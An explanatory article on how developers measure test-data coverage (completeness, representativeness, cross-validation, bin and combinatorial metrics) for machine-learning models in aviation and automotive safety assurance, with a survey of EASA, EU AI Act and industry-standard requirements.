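# Sampling coverage and cross-validation coverage as verification criteria for machine-learning models in safety assurance

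## What it means to cover the inputs of a machine-learning model

Sampling coverage and cross-validation coverage are two measures of how thoroughly developers have tested a machine-learning model. Sampling coverage describes how well a set of test inputs matches the inputs the model will receive in use. Cross-validation coverage describes how much of the available data, or how many of the conditions in it, developers held out for testing during cross-validation. Both matter most where a model's errors can injure people, as in aircraft collision avoidance, driving and medical diagnosis, because developers must show that the model is safe enough before release. Neither term has a standard definition. Engineers use "coverage" for several quantities, and a high figure for one may not be evidence of a high figure for another.

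### Training, validation and test data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect images, label the pedestrians in them, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A model can match the labels by memorising them. *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out that a model that just repeated the labels of its training examples would score perfectly on them but predict nothing useful about new data. This fault is called overfitting, and it is why developers test models on data kept out of training.

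Developers usually divide the data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, choose between versions of it using the validation set, and estimate the chosen version's error on the test set. The validation and test sets have to be separate because repeatedly tuning a model against the same examples gradually fits it to them, so its score on those examples overstates how well it will do on new ones. In software engineering, "validation" instead means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) note in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of safety evidence for machine-learning models.

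Safety work often goes further by hiding some verification data from the developers. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask for a separate set of such data in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers who know a particular test example can train the model until it passes, but the model may still fail in the same way on other inputs.

A test score is evidence of performance in use only under an assumption about where the data came from. The simplest assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same probability distribution and no draw influences another. For safety, the relevant distribution is the input distribution, which describes the inputs a model meets in use and how often each kind occurs. If the test inputs are independent draws from it, the test error rate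 estimates the error rate in use. Papernot (2018) observes in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that the designers of almost all learning algorithms assumed identical distributions in training and in use. The scikit-learn developers warn that i.i.d. data "rarely holds in practice". For example, consecutive frames of one video resemble each other, as do repeated scans of one patient, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand unrelated images.

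A random split can also be unrepresentative by chance. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives an example with the iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. One random split put 38, 28 and 34 flowers of the three species in the training set, leaving 12, 22 and 16 for the test set. If a class is rare, the test set may contain no examples of it. The usual remedy is stratification, which samples each class in its original proportion, but it works only for classes that are already labelled.

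### The operational design domain and the safety case

To judge whether they are testing the right inputs, developers need a statement of the conditions, with their ranges, under which the system is meant to operate. This is called the operational design domain (ODD). For a driver-assistance system, it might list motorways, speeds up to 130 km/h, daylight and darkness, and rain up to a certain intensity. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center treat the ODD as the definition of the input space of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance.

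A model can accept far more inputs than it can be expected to receive in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a model for greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, which will process any array of that size, including pure noise, although the images that a camera on the road would produce occupy a small part of that space. They also separate the effects of the environment from the effects of faults elsewhere in the system, so a fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens to what they call the failure domain. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) adds a distinction between "in-ODD" inputs, which fit the model's defined input space, and "in-distribution" inputs, which also fit the function that its developers had in mind during training. An input can therefore satisfy every limit in the ODD and still be unlike anything the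 developers collected.

Ashmore and colleagues define verification as the production of auditable evidence that a model will continue to meet its requirements on inputs absent from the training data. A verification criterion is a condition that this evidence must meet before anyone accepts the model as verified, such as "at least 50 test images for every combination of light and weather in the ODD". The evidence goes into a safety case, which Hawkins and colleagues define as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A test directly establishes only how the model behaved on the test inputs. Extending that result to the whole ODD needs a justification, which coverage figures commonly provide.

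### Why code coverage does not carry over

Engineers who test ordinary software measure coverage of the code rather than the inputs. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that they trigger. Suppose a program sounds a warning when an aircraft descends below 500 feet. If no test goes below 500 feet, the warning branch never runs, and a coverage tool reports it as unexecuted. This is useful because a programmer wrote that branch to handle a particular case, so an unexecuted branch points to an untested case.

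A neural network's code does not have a separate branch for each case. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The code performs the same series of matrix calculations for every image, and the weights determine how the network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post. Papernot explains that a single pass through most modern implementations will probably execute every line of code.

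Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared code coverage with neuron activation in *DeepXplore*, a study of testing methods for neural networks. For most of their networks, one randomly chosen input gave 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Ten inputs gave 100% code coverage for every network. A developer could therefore report complete code coverage after testing ten pictures of an empty road. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that high branch coverage of the code for a neuron "tells little, if anything" about the trained network. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which describes another testing tool, also rejects a naive use of branch coverage. Code coverage remains useful for the conventional software around the network, such as the code that reads the camera.

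Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In their example, a network has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary photographs seldom activate both strongly, so a great deal of random testing could miss a fault that appears only with a clown's red nose. In their networks, ten random inputs never activated more than 34% of the neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), however, cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly 100%, and rejects the measure as too coarse. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since Pei and colleagues found that raising it lowered coverage for every input-selection method they tried. Papernot objects more fundamentally that what a network has learned lies in complex arrangements of many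 neurons, which a count of single neurons does not always reflect.

Because of these difficulties, much safety assurance work has shifted from examining the model's internals to measuring how well the test inputs cover the ODD.

### Sampling coverage: completeness and representativeness

Sampling coverage is how well a set of test inputs covers the input distribution. It has two parts. Completeness is whether every relevant region or combination of conditions in the ODD contains test inputs, and representativeness is whether the test inputs occur in the proportions expected in use. Stefani and colleagues make the same division, following the European aviation regulator, which asks for both.

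A data set can have one without the other. For example, a pedestrian detector might have an ODD with only two factors, light and road surface, and two test sets of 1,000 images each.

| Condition | Share in use | Images in set A | Images in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry road | 60% | 250 | 550 |
| Night, dry road | 25% | 250 | 300 |
| Day, wet road | 10% | 250 | 150 |
| Night, wet road | 5% | 250 | 0 |

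Set A is complete, since it contains images of all four combinations, but it is far from representative because wet roads at night make up a quarter of the test and a twentieth of actual driving. Set B is representative for each factor separately, with 70% daytime images and 85% dry roads, as in actual driving, but it is incomplete because it has no images of wet roads at night.

Suppose the detector fails on 1% of images in the first three conditions and on 40% of images of wet roads at night. Its true error rate in use is 2.95%. Its average error on set A would be 10.75%, which is much too high, but the developers can correct this by weighting the error rate for each condition by that condition's share in use, which gives 2.95%. On set B the detector would show an error of 1%. Reweighting cannot correct this, because set B has no images of wet roads at night.

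Set B would pass the representativeness check that Stefani and colleagues propose, which compares each ODD parameter with its expected distribution separately. It would fail their second check, for completeness, which covers combinations of parameters. Comparing the counts of all four combinations with their expected values would also reveal the problem, since 1,000 images should include about 50 of wet roads at night. This comparison only works when the expected count is well above zero. A sample of 1,000 will almost always miss a combination that occurs once in 100,000 images, so its absence doesn't indicate a sampling problem.

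Real ODDs have many more combinations than four. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for 43 types of road sign that must cope with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images could not cover them all even with one image each. In their example, a systematic check might show that the data have no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that complete coverage is unachievable for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

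The two parts of sampling coverage also conflict. Data that faithfully represent normal operation will contain few unusual combinations of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a car with its high beam on in fog and rain, on an icy road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. This situation lies inside the ODD but would hardly ever appear in a representative sample. They respond by concentrating the verification data on difficult conditions, which improves completeness but makes the data less representative.

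Terms vary between authors. Ashmore and colleagues call a data set "complete" when it has both suitable distributions and suitable combinations of features, so the term includes both parts of sampling coverage. They use "balanced" only for the internal make-up of a data set, such as equal numbers in each class. Set A is perfectly balanced across its four conditions, which makes it unrepresentative. Imbalance can also be a problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was meant for both sexes, but 93.6% of its training data came from male patients.

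### Five-fold cross-validation, step by step

Setting data aside for testing leaves less for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Cross-validation reduces this problem by using each example for both training and testing, in different rounds. The scikit-learn guide demonstrates the procedure with a linear classifier on the iris dataset, which contains 150 flowers.

1. Divide the flowers into five parts, called folds, of 30 flowers each. In this example every fold contains ten flowers of each species.
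2. Train a model on folds 2 to 5, which hold 120 flowers, and test it on the 30 flowers in fold 1.
3. Train a new model from scratch on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, and test it on fold 2. Continue until each fold has served once as the test set.
4. Average the five scores.

The five models correctly classified 29, 30, 29, 29 and 30 of their 30 test flowers. Together they made three errors on 150 flowers, for an average accuracy of 98%. This procedure is called k-fold cross-validation, where k is the number of folds, commonly five or ten. The largest possible k is the number of examples, in which case each model trains on all but one of them.

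That average comes from five different models. Developers who then train a final model on all 150 flowers will release a sixth, which no fold has tested. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many such data sets, not the error of the particular model in hand.

### Three meanings of cross-validation coverage

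"Coverage" can refer to at least three properties of this procedure, which are easier to keep apart under separate names.

*Point coverage* is the share of data points that are tested in some fold. In k-fold cross-validation it is always 100%. Raschka counts this as an advantage over repeated random splits, which may never test some examples, and it is an advantage when data are scarce. But it is not evidence of safety, because the procedure guarantees it whatever the data contain. In an example from the scikit-learn guide, 45 examples of a common class are followed by five of a rare one, and the data are split into three folds without shuffling. Point coverage is 100%, but all five rare examples land in the last fold, so two of the three models are tested on no rare examples and the third is trained on none.

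*Group coverage* is the share of groups or operating conditions that are held out whole in some fold. A group might be a patient, a hospital, a road or a type of weather. Grouped folds keep all the data from one group together, so each model is tested on groups absent from its training data. In the scikit-learn guide's example, ten measurements from three people are divided into three folds with one person in each, so each test measures how the model performs on a new person. Ordinary random folds would spread each person's measurements across training and test data, and a model could score well by learning to recognise the individuals.

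Group coverage depends on how developers group the data and what total they count against, and they should state both. Folds that hold out whole patients, for example, do not necessarily hold out a whole hospital. As for the total, if an ODD lists eight types of weather and the data contain six, grouped folds can hold out all six, which is 100% of the types in the data but 75% of those in the ODD. The ODD figure is the relevant one for a safety case, because the other can reach 100% however narrow the data are. From here on, "cross-validation coverage" means group coverage unless stated otherwise.

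*Interval coverage*, a term from statistics, is how often an interval contains the true value. After cross-validation, a developer may report an error rate with a 90% confidence interval, which should contain the true error rate nine times in ten. Bates and colleagues simulated a case with 90 observations of 1,000 features each, and intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula treats the test errors as independent, but they are correlated because each data point is used for both training and testing. To achieve the intended coverage, the intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide.

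The same term applies to intervals around single predictions, such as an estimate that an obstacle is 40 metres away, give or take three. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to derive the margin from cross-validation. The developer collects the errors on all the held-out points, finds the size that, say, 90% of them do not exceed, and puts that margin around each prediction of a model trained on all the data. The method works well in practice but does not guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Interval coverage, in either form, is a property of a statistical method and does not show which operating conditions the developers tested.

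### A running example: 10,000 images and no failures

Suppose the developers of a road-obstacle detector test it on 10,000 images drawn independently and at random from the input distribution, and it handles all of them correctly. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 images in use shows a lorry lying on its side across the lane, and that the detector fails on every such image. This is a rare failure mode, a repeatable way of failing that is triggered by conditions that seldom occur.

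A detector with this fault and no others has about a 37% chance of a perfect score. Each randomly drawn image has a 0.9999 probability of not showing an overturned lorry, so the probability that none of the 10,000 images shows one is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. A fleet of vehicles that processed a million independent images a day would encounter about 100 overturned lorries daily, and the detector would miss all of them.

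The test set is a fair random draw, so it is as representative as can be expected for its size. Whether a completeness check would reveal that overturned vehicles are missing depends on whether the ODD lists them. If it does, the check will show an empty cell, and the developers can collect or simulate such images. If nobody thought to list them, the same test set may score 100% for completeness.

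Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation cannot test a model on an overturned lorry, because none of these images shows one. It divides the images into folds of 1,000, trains ten models on 9,000 images each, and uses every image once for testing, so point coverage is 100%. Reshuffling the images into new folds does not add the missing case. Grouped folds have the same limit, because developers can hold out only groups that the data contain. Keevers (2019), of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues more generally in *Cross-validation is Insufficient for Model Validation* that cross-validation is unsuited to the problem of missing data, and recommends supplementing it with deliberate sampling and designed experiments.

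## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask of test data

Under the main rules and standards for aviation and road vehicles, test data should be complete and representative. None of the finalized documents sets a minimum number of examples or a percentage of the ODD that a test set must cover, so developers have to propose and defend their own measure. Most of the documents are voluntary, advisory or still in draft.

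### EASA's objectives for data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and equipment in Europe, gives the most detailed treatment. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. The paper consists of numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept. It has no legal force of its own, and EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a formal document for settling an open question with one applicant.

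Under EASA's objective DA-04, developers specify the quality their data must have, including completeness, representativeness and the degree of independence between the training, validation and test sets. Under DM-07, they check the data against those requirements. Near the end of the process, they confirm under DM-08 that the test set covers the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and under LM-16 that they evaluated the trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". EASA does not define the "necessary level" in DM-08.

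EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing each ODD parameter into ranges, which splits the input space into a grid of boxes, and counting the data points in each box. Ten altitude ranges and five visibility ranges, for example, would make 50 boxes. The developer decides how many ranges to use and how many points a box needs. EASA also suggests compressing the data into two or three dimensions with principal component analysis and looking for empty areas in the plot. Drawing on MLEAP, a research project that tried out such methods, EASA accepts that developers must assess completeness case by case and will usually need extensive expert judgement.

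EASA defines data as representative if they were sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". The words in brackets matter because sampling evenly across conditions would produce something like set A in the earlier example, which was complete but far from representative. For simple parameters such as altitude or image brightness, developers can compare the data with the expected distribution using standard statistical tests such as chi-square. EASA warns that this may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests instead using a trained discriminator, a function that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the expected distribution. It also concedes that reliable information about the distributions in an ODD is hard to get, which limits all of these methods.

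The paper's Objective LM-13 calls for separate robustness tests with snow, fog and other difficult conditions, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and inputs designed to make the model fail. Developers can therefore avoid the conflict between the two parts of sampling coverage by keeping one representative set for estimating the error rate and putting the unusual cases in the robustness tests.

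### How much "all pairs" covers

The requirement in LM-16 comes closest to a threshold, since "all" means 100%. What counts as "all" depends on how finely the developer divides each parameter, which EASA leaves open. The road-sign classifier from the AMLAS guidance, for example, has 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and occlusion. If the developer only has to cover every pair of values, such as "40 mph sign, light rain" or "early morning, half hidden", there are 1,107 pairs, which could fit into 344 well-chosen images. Those images would contain only 2% of the full combinations, so a fault that appears only when three or four conditions occur together could easily go undetected.

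The count also does not reveal parameters that nobody listed. To find those, EASA relies on subject-matter experts, who review the ODD's parameters and ranges under DA-07, and on developers, who reassess the ODD under DM-08. In the obstacle detector example, these reviews are the only steps discussed here that might add overturned lorries to the list.

EASA does ask for a number of another kind. Under LM-04, applicants must give a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between a model's error during development and its error in use. The bound holds with a stated probability, and the applicant chooses both figures. One classical version depends on the number of training examples, *n*, and on the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a family of models is:

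gap < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For a VC dimension of one million and ten million training examples, the formula gives about 0.55. The bound therefore allows a model with no training errors to be wrong more than half the time. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds computed from a large test set instead. Both kinds of bound assume that the data come from the input distribution, so neither removes the need to show that the data are representative.

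### Cross-validation and independent test data

In Issue 02, EASA treats cross-validation as a tool for choosing a model. Objective LM-07-SL lists "k-fold sampling", along with holdout data and random resampling, as a way to estimate the bias and variance of a family of models. Bias is the error from a model being too simple, and variance is how much the result changes with the training data. Verification comes later and uses the trained model's performance on the test set, under LM-09, and then the performance of the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, under IMP-08. EASA does not mention k-fold sampling under either of these objectives.

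Under EASA's independence requirement, the test set for a safety-related application must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Cross-validation keeps the data separate within each round, but if the final model is trained on all the data, none is left for an independent test. Developers can meet the requirement by setting a test set aside first and cross-validating on the rest. They may later need to set aside another, because EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test result may invalidate the test set.

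EASA lets the buyer of a model rely on the supplier's documentation for the bias and variance estimates, if the documentation is thorough enough, but still requires the buyer to assemble a test set.

Checking that the data sets share no data points does not catch near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames from one landing approach, so developers also need to keep related data points in the same set. EASA expects the sets to be strictly independent for critical functions but would allow some overlap for low-criticality ones.

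### From guidance towards binding rules

Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which is binding law, requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, but it gives no figures. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's performance before release. Validation data may be part of the training set, in a "fixed or variable split". Cross-validation uses a variable split, so the data it holds out count as validation data under the Act.

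These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 of the Act obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it makes aviation rules. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. The NPA differs from Issue 02 mainly in legal standing. Issue 02 sets out what EASA is likely to expect of applicants, whereas applicants would have to meet any specifications that EASA adopts and applies to their domain. *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology, so they are unlikely to set a minimum number of images per condition.

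The proposal is not yet binding. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task, with a second proposal planned to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to systems that act with little or no human involvement, and to two further techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Coverage therefore has to extend beyond data sets. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that correctness, completeness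 and representativeness now also apply to training scenarios and knowledge bases. The draft also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to collect real-world data. These could help with rare conditions, since they can record situations that the developers did not think to list. Issue 03 remains non-binding, and comments on it closed on 12 August.

EASA's recent advice to other regulators consists of questions and contains no figures. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that they ask applicants how they selected their data, whether the data are representative, and whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

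### The unpublished joint standard

Aviation regulators often leave technical detail to industry standards. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are jointly writing the planned standard for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983. EASA plans to refine its means of compliance for DA-04, the data-quality objective, as this work progresses.

The standard has not yet been published. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives a target of June 2027 for a companion document on use cases. The standard's data requirements are therefore not final, and no developer can yet claim to comply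 with them.

### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle standards start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera may fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly, look for unknown ones through methods such as long road trials, and must show that the remaining risk from both is acceptable.

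The numbers used under ISO 21448 measure risk. Developers choose and justify an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more accidents than a human driver, and a validation target derived from it, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. A validation target addresses rare failures more directly than a coverage figure does, but it is only meaningful if the test driving resembles real driving.

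ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles and covers data sets in much more detail. Developers derive requirements for their data from the system's safety requirements, then verify that the data meet them. They have to consider properties such as completeness, representativeness and the independence of data sets. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO must later turn into a full standard or withdraw.

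UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case. It lists common pitfalls and the topics the case must address, including the ODD and the data behind any machine learning. It sets no pass mark for a vehicle's performance. A developer could cite cross-validation, but would have to convince an independent assessor that it supports the claim.

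All three are voluntary, but regulators can give such standards indirect weight. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a binding rule for automated lane-keeping systems, the people who assess those systems should be competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448.

### AMLAS

AMLAS, the method by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is free guidance, with no legal force, on how to connect data to a safety case. Developers state data requirements under four headings (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance), justify them, show that the data meet them, and explain any gaps. Relevance and balance together cover much of what EASA calls representativeness, but AMLAS allows verification data that over-represent difficult conditions. Because AMLAS also calls for verification data that the developers have not seen, they can use their own cross-validation to support their choice of model, but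 not to replace verification.

The documents that exist in final form compare as follows.

| Document | Completeness required? | Representativeness required? | Numerical threshold? | Role of cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Yes, across the ODD | Yes | None, except "all pairs" of ODD parameters, with ranges left open | Choosing a model |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Article 10 | "To the best extent possible" | "Sufficiently" | None | Validation, not testing |
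| ISO 21448 | For scenarios, by argument | For validation driving, by argument | Developer sets a risk target | None set |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, as a data property | Yes, as a data property | None | None set |
| UL 4600 | By argument in the safety case | By argument in the safety case | None | None set; developer must justify it |
| AMLAS | Yes, with gaps explained | Partly, as relevance and balance | None | Development only |

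### Whether rules should set a threshold

The best argument for leaving thresholds open is that a coverage percentage depends on how developers divide the ODD into a grid. Ten thousand images can fill all four boxes of a grid with two kinds of light and two kinds of road surface. If the developers describe the same ODD with ten parameters of four ranges each, the grid has 1,048,576 boxes, and the same images fill less than 1% of them. Developers could therefore meet a 95% coverage requirement more easily by choosing a coarser grid. Risks also differ between applications, and a tool that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot does not need the same evidence as one that guides a landing.

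For the most critical conventional avionics software, the standard DO-178C requires tests that exercise every statement and every decision, and that show each condition changing a decision's outcome by itself. That criterion works because the things to cover can be listed from the code, whereas the developers of a machine-learning model write that list themselves.

The argument against open thresholds is that they give an assessor little basis for rejecting an application. If a rule requires only the "necessary level" of completeness, developers can collect whatever data are convenient, measure the coverage, and then argue that this level was necessary. Two applicants can also meet the same objective with very different amounts of evidence. EASA recognises part of this problem and, for representativeness, asks applicants to set the requirements for their checking methods beforehand, to avoid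 "a posteriori justification".

These arguments, one about a universal number and the other about having no number, are compatible. A regulator could require each applicant to set the grid, the minimum count per box and the acceptable error rate before collecting test data, and to have independent experts review them. A Certification Review Item could record the agreement. This would stop developers from adjusting the standard to fit the result, but they could still overlook a condition.

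## Theory: how coverage of an input space is measured

Setting a coverage target requires choosing a formula, and the choice matters because one data set can score well on one measure and badly on another. Set B from the pedestrian-detector example illustrates the differences. Its 1,000 images show dry roads by day (550), dry roads at night (300) and wet roads by day (150), but no wet roads at night, which make up 5% of actual driving.

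### Bins

The simplest measure uses the grid over the operational design domain (ODD) that EASA suggests for checking completeness. Bin coverage is the share of the grid's cells that contain at least one test input:

bin coverage = occupied cells / possible cells

Set B occupies three of the four cells, so its bin coverage is 75%. Bin coverage counts every cell equally, regardless of how much driving falls in it. Set B's three cells account for 95% of driving, but a test set that lacked only dry roads by day would also have 75% coverage while leaving 60% of driving untested.

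Developers also have to decide which cells to include. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, remove cells that are physically impossible or pose no danger, which cut the number of cells in their collision-avoidance study by roughly 60%. They require at least one data point in every remaining cell. They would also let developers drop very improbable cells if the certification authority agrees, but this weakens any claim about rare failures, which may lie in those cells.

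*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives an example of how much these decisions affect the score. Six data points occupy three cells of a 27-cell grid, for a coverage of 11%. Excluding six impossible cells raises this to 14%. If the developers instead want extra data in important cells, up to nine points each, full coverage takes 75 points. Five of the six data points count toward that total, for a coverage of 7%.

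A single input is thin evidence about a whole cell. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore set a minimum count, *n*, and give partial credit below it:

coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, inputs in the cell) / (*n* × number of cells)

With a minimum of 200 images per cell, set B scores (200 + 200 + 150 + 0) / 800, or 69%. De Gelder and colleagues define each cell as a type of traffic scenario, such as a car cutting in, paired with a tag, such as "actor at left". They also measure how much of their recorded data the scenario types describe. In more than 40,000 km of motorway driving, ten types accounted for about 75% of recorded moments. Adding an eleventh type, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would have raised the figure to 100% without any new data.

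The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of factors. Twenty factors with three values each make 3,486,784,401 cells, and a camera that recorded an image from a new cell every second would take about 110 years to cover them all.

An occupied cell can still contain a fault. Suppose the lowest visibility range runs from 0 to 200 metres, and the only test image in it has a visibility of 180 metres. The cell counts as covered even if the detector fails below 50 metres. Narrower ranges would put these visibilities in separate cells but increase the number of cells. Stefani and colleagues compare the problem to a model of conventional software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Placing an input in a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

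### Combinations of *t* factors

Developers can avoid the exponential growth by covering every combination of any *t* factors instead of all factors at once. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, give the definition

*t*-way coverage = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

where *D*ᵗ is the set of *t*-way value combinations in the data and *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid ones. Set B has 100% one-way coverage, because day, night, dry and wet all appear in it, but 75% two-way coverage.

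Twenty two-valued factors form 190 pairs of factors, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 760 value pairs. The same factors have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. Eight tests are enough to cover all 760 pairs:

1. In the first test, set every factor to 0.
2. In the other seven tests, set each factor to 1 four times and to 0 three times, choosing a different four tests for each factor. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is more than the 20 needed.

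Any two factors are both 0 in the first test. Each factor is 1 in four of the seven later tests, so the two must both be 1 in at least one of them. Their sets of four tests differ, so each factor is also 1 in some test where the other is 0. Pairwise coverage is therefore 100%, although 1,048,568 full combinations remain untested.

Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that occurs only when three factors combine. Suppose a developer tests a detector on a dry day without oncoming headlights, a rainy day with headlights, a dry night with headlights, and a rainy night without them. These four tests cover all 12 value pairs, but a detector that fails only when rain, darkness and headlights coincide passes them all. Three-way coverage would expose the fault, though 20 two-valued factors have 9,120 three-way combinations to cover, compared with 760 pairs.

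Testers of conventional software accept small values of *t* because most faults come from interactions between two, three or four components. The mathematics does not guarantee that this holds for a learned model. The method is still useful for detecting gaps, and *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies it to camera images, using a model of the environment to find where data are missing.

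Critics object that most of the combinations in *U*ᵗ would never occur naturally, so the measure penalises a data set for lacking them. Set-difference coverage avoids this by comparing the data with a second data set, *B*, instead of with every possible combination:

set difference = |*B*ᵗ \ *A*ᵗ| / |*B*ᵗ|

This is the share of *B*'s combinations that are absent from *A*, so a low figure is good. Suppose images from the field show all four combinations in the pedestrian example, and set B lacks one of them. The difference is then 25%. In the opposite direction it is 0%, because set B has no combination that the field images lack. A condition missing from both data sets, such as an overturned lorry, does not change the figure.

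### Hulls, spheres and densities

Geometric measures represent each input as a point in a space with one axis per factor. Unlike measures based on bins or combinations, they account for how far apart two inputs are.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Coverage is the hull's volume divided by the volume of the ODD. In a rectangular ODD with two factors, four images at the corners give 100% coverage even if the interior is empty. Stefani and colleagues' work on representativeness cites findings by Hirschle and others that new samples inside the hull don't increase coverage and that the method scales poorly to many factors.

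The hull also includes points outside the ODD when the ODD is not convex. Suppose a vehicle may drive at up to 50 km/h in any visibility and at up to 130 km/h when visibility exceeds 500 metres. A hull around valid test points would include 80 km/h at 300 metres, which is outside the ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) compares several ways of deriving an ODD from data, and its kernel-based method substantially outperformed the hull on non-convex two-dimensional domains.

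Another approach draws a sphere of radius *r* around each sample and divides the total volume of the spheres by the volume of the ODD. The result depends heavily on the radius. For 100 samples in a unit square, a radius of 0.01 gives 3% coverage and a radius of 0.1 gives 314%, because overlapping areas count more than once. With ten factors instead of two, filling the space with spheres of radius 0.1 would take at least 3.9 billion samples.

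Kernel density estimation replaces the hard edge of each sphere with a weight, and adds up the weights at every point *x*:

density(*x*) = (1 / *nh*ᵈ) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

Here *n* is the number of samples, *d* is the number of factors, *K* is the weighting function and *h* is its width. Developers can then look for regions of low density. Hirschle found that a measure of this kind scaled better and could locate gaps, but its result depends on *h*. For example, three samples might have visibilities of 2, 3 and 8 km in an ODD that runs from 0 to 10 km. If all samples within distance *h* get equal weight, the density at 5 km is zero when *h* is 1 km. When *h* is 3 km, the density there is 0.17 per km, which is above the ODD's average of 0.1, so the measure no longer shows a gap.

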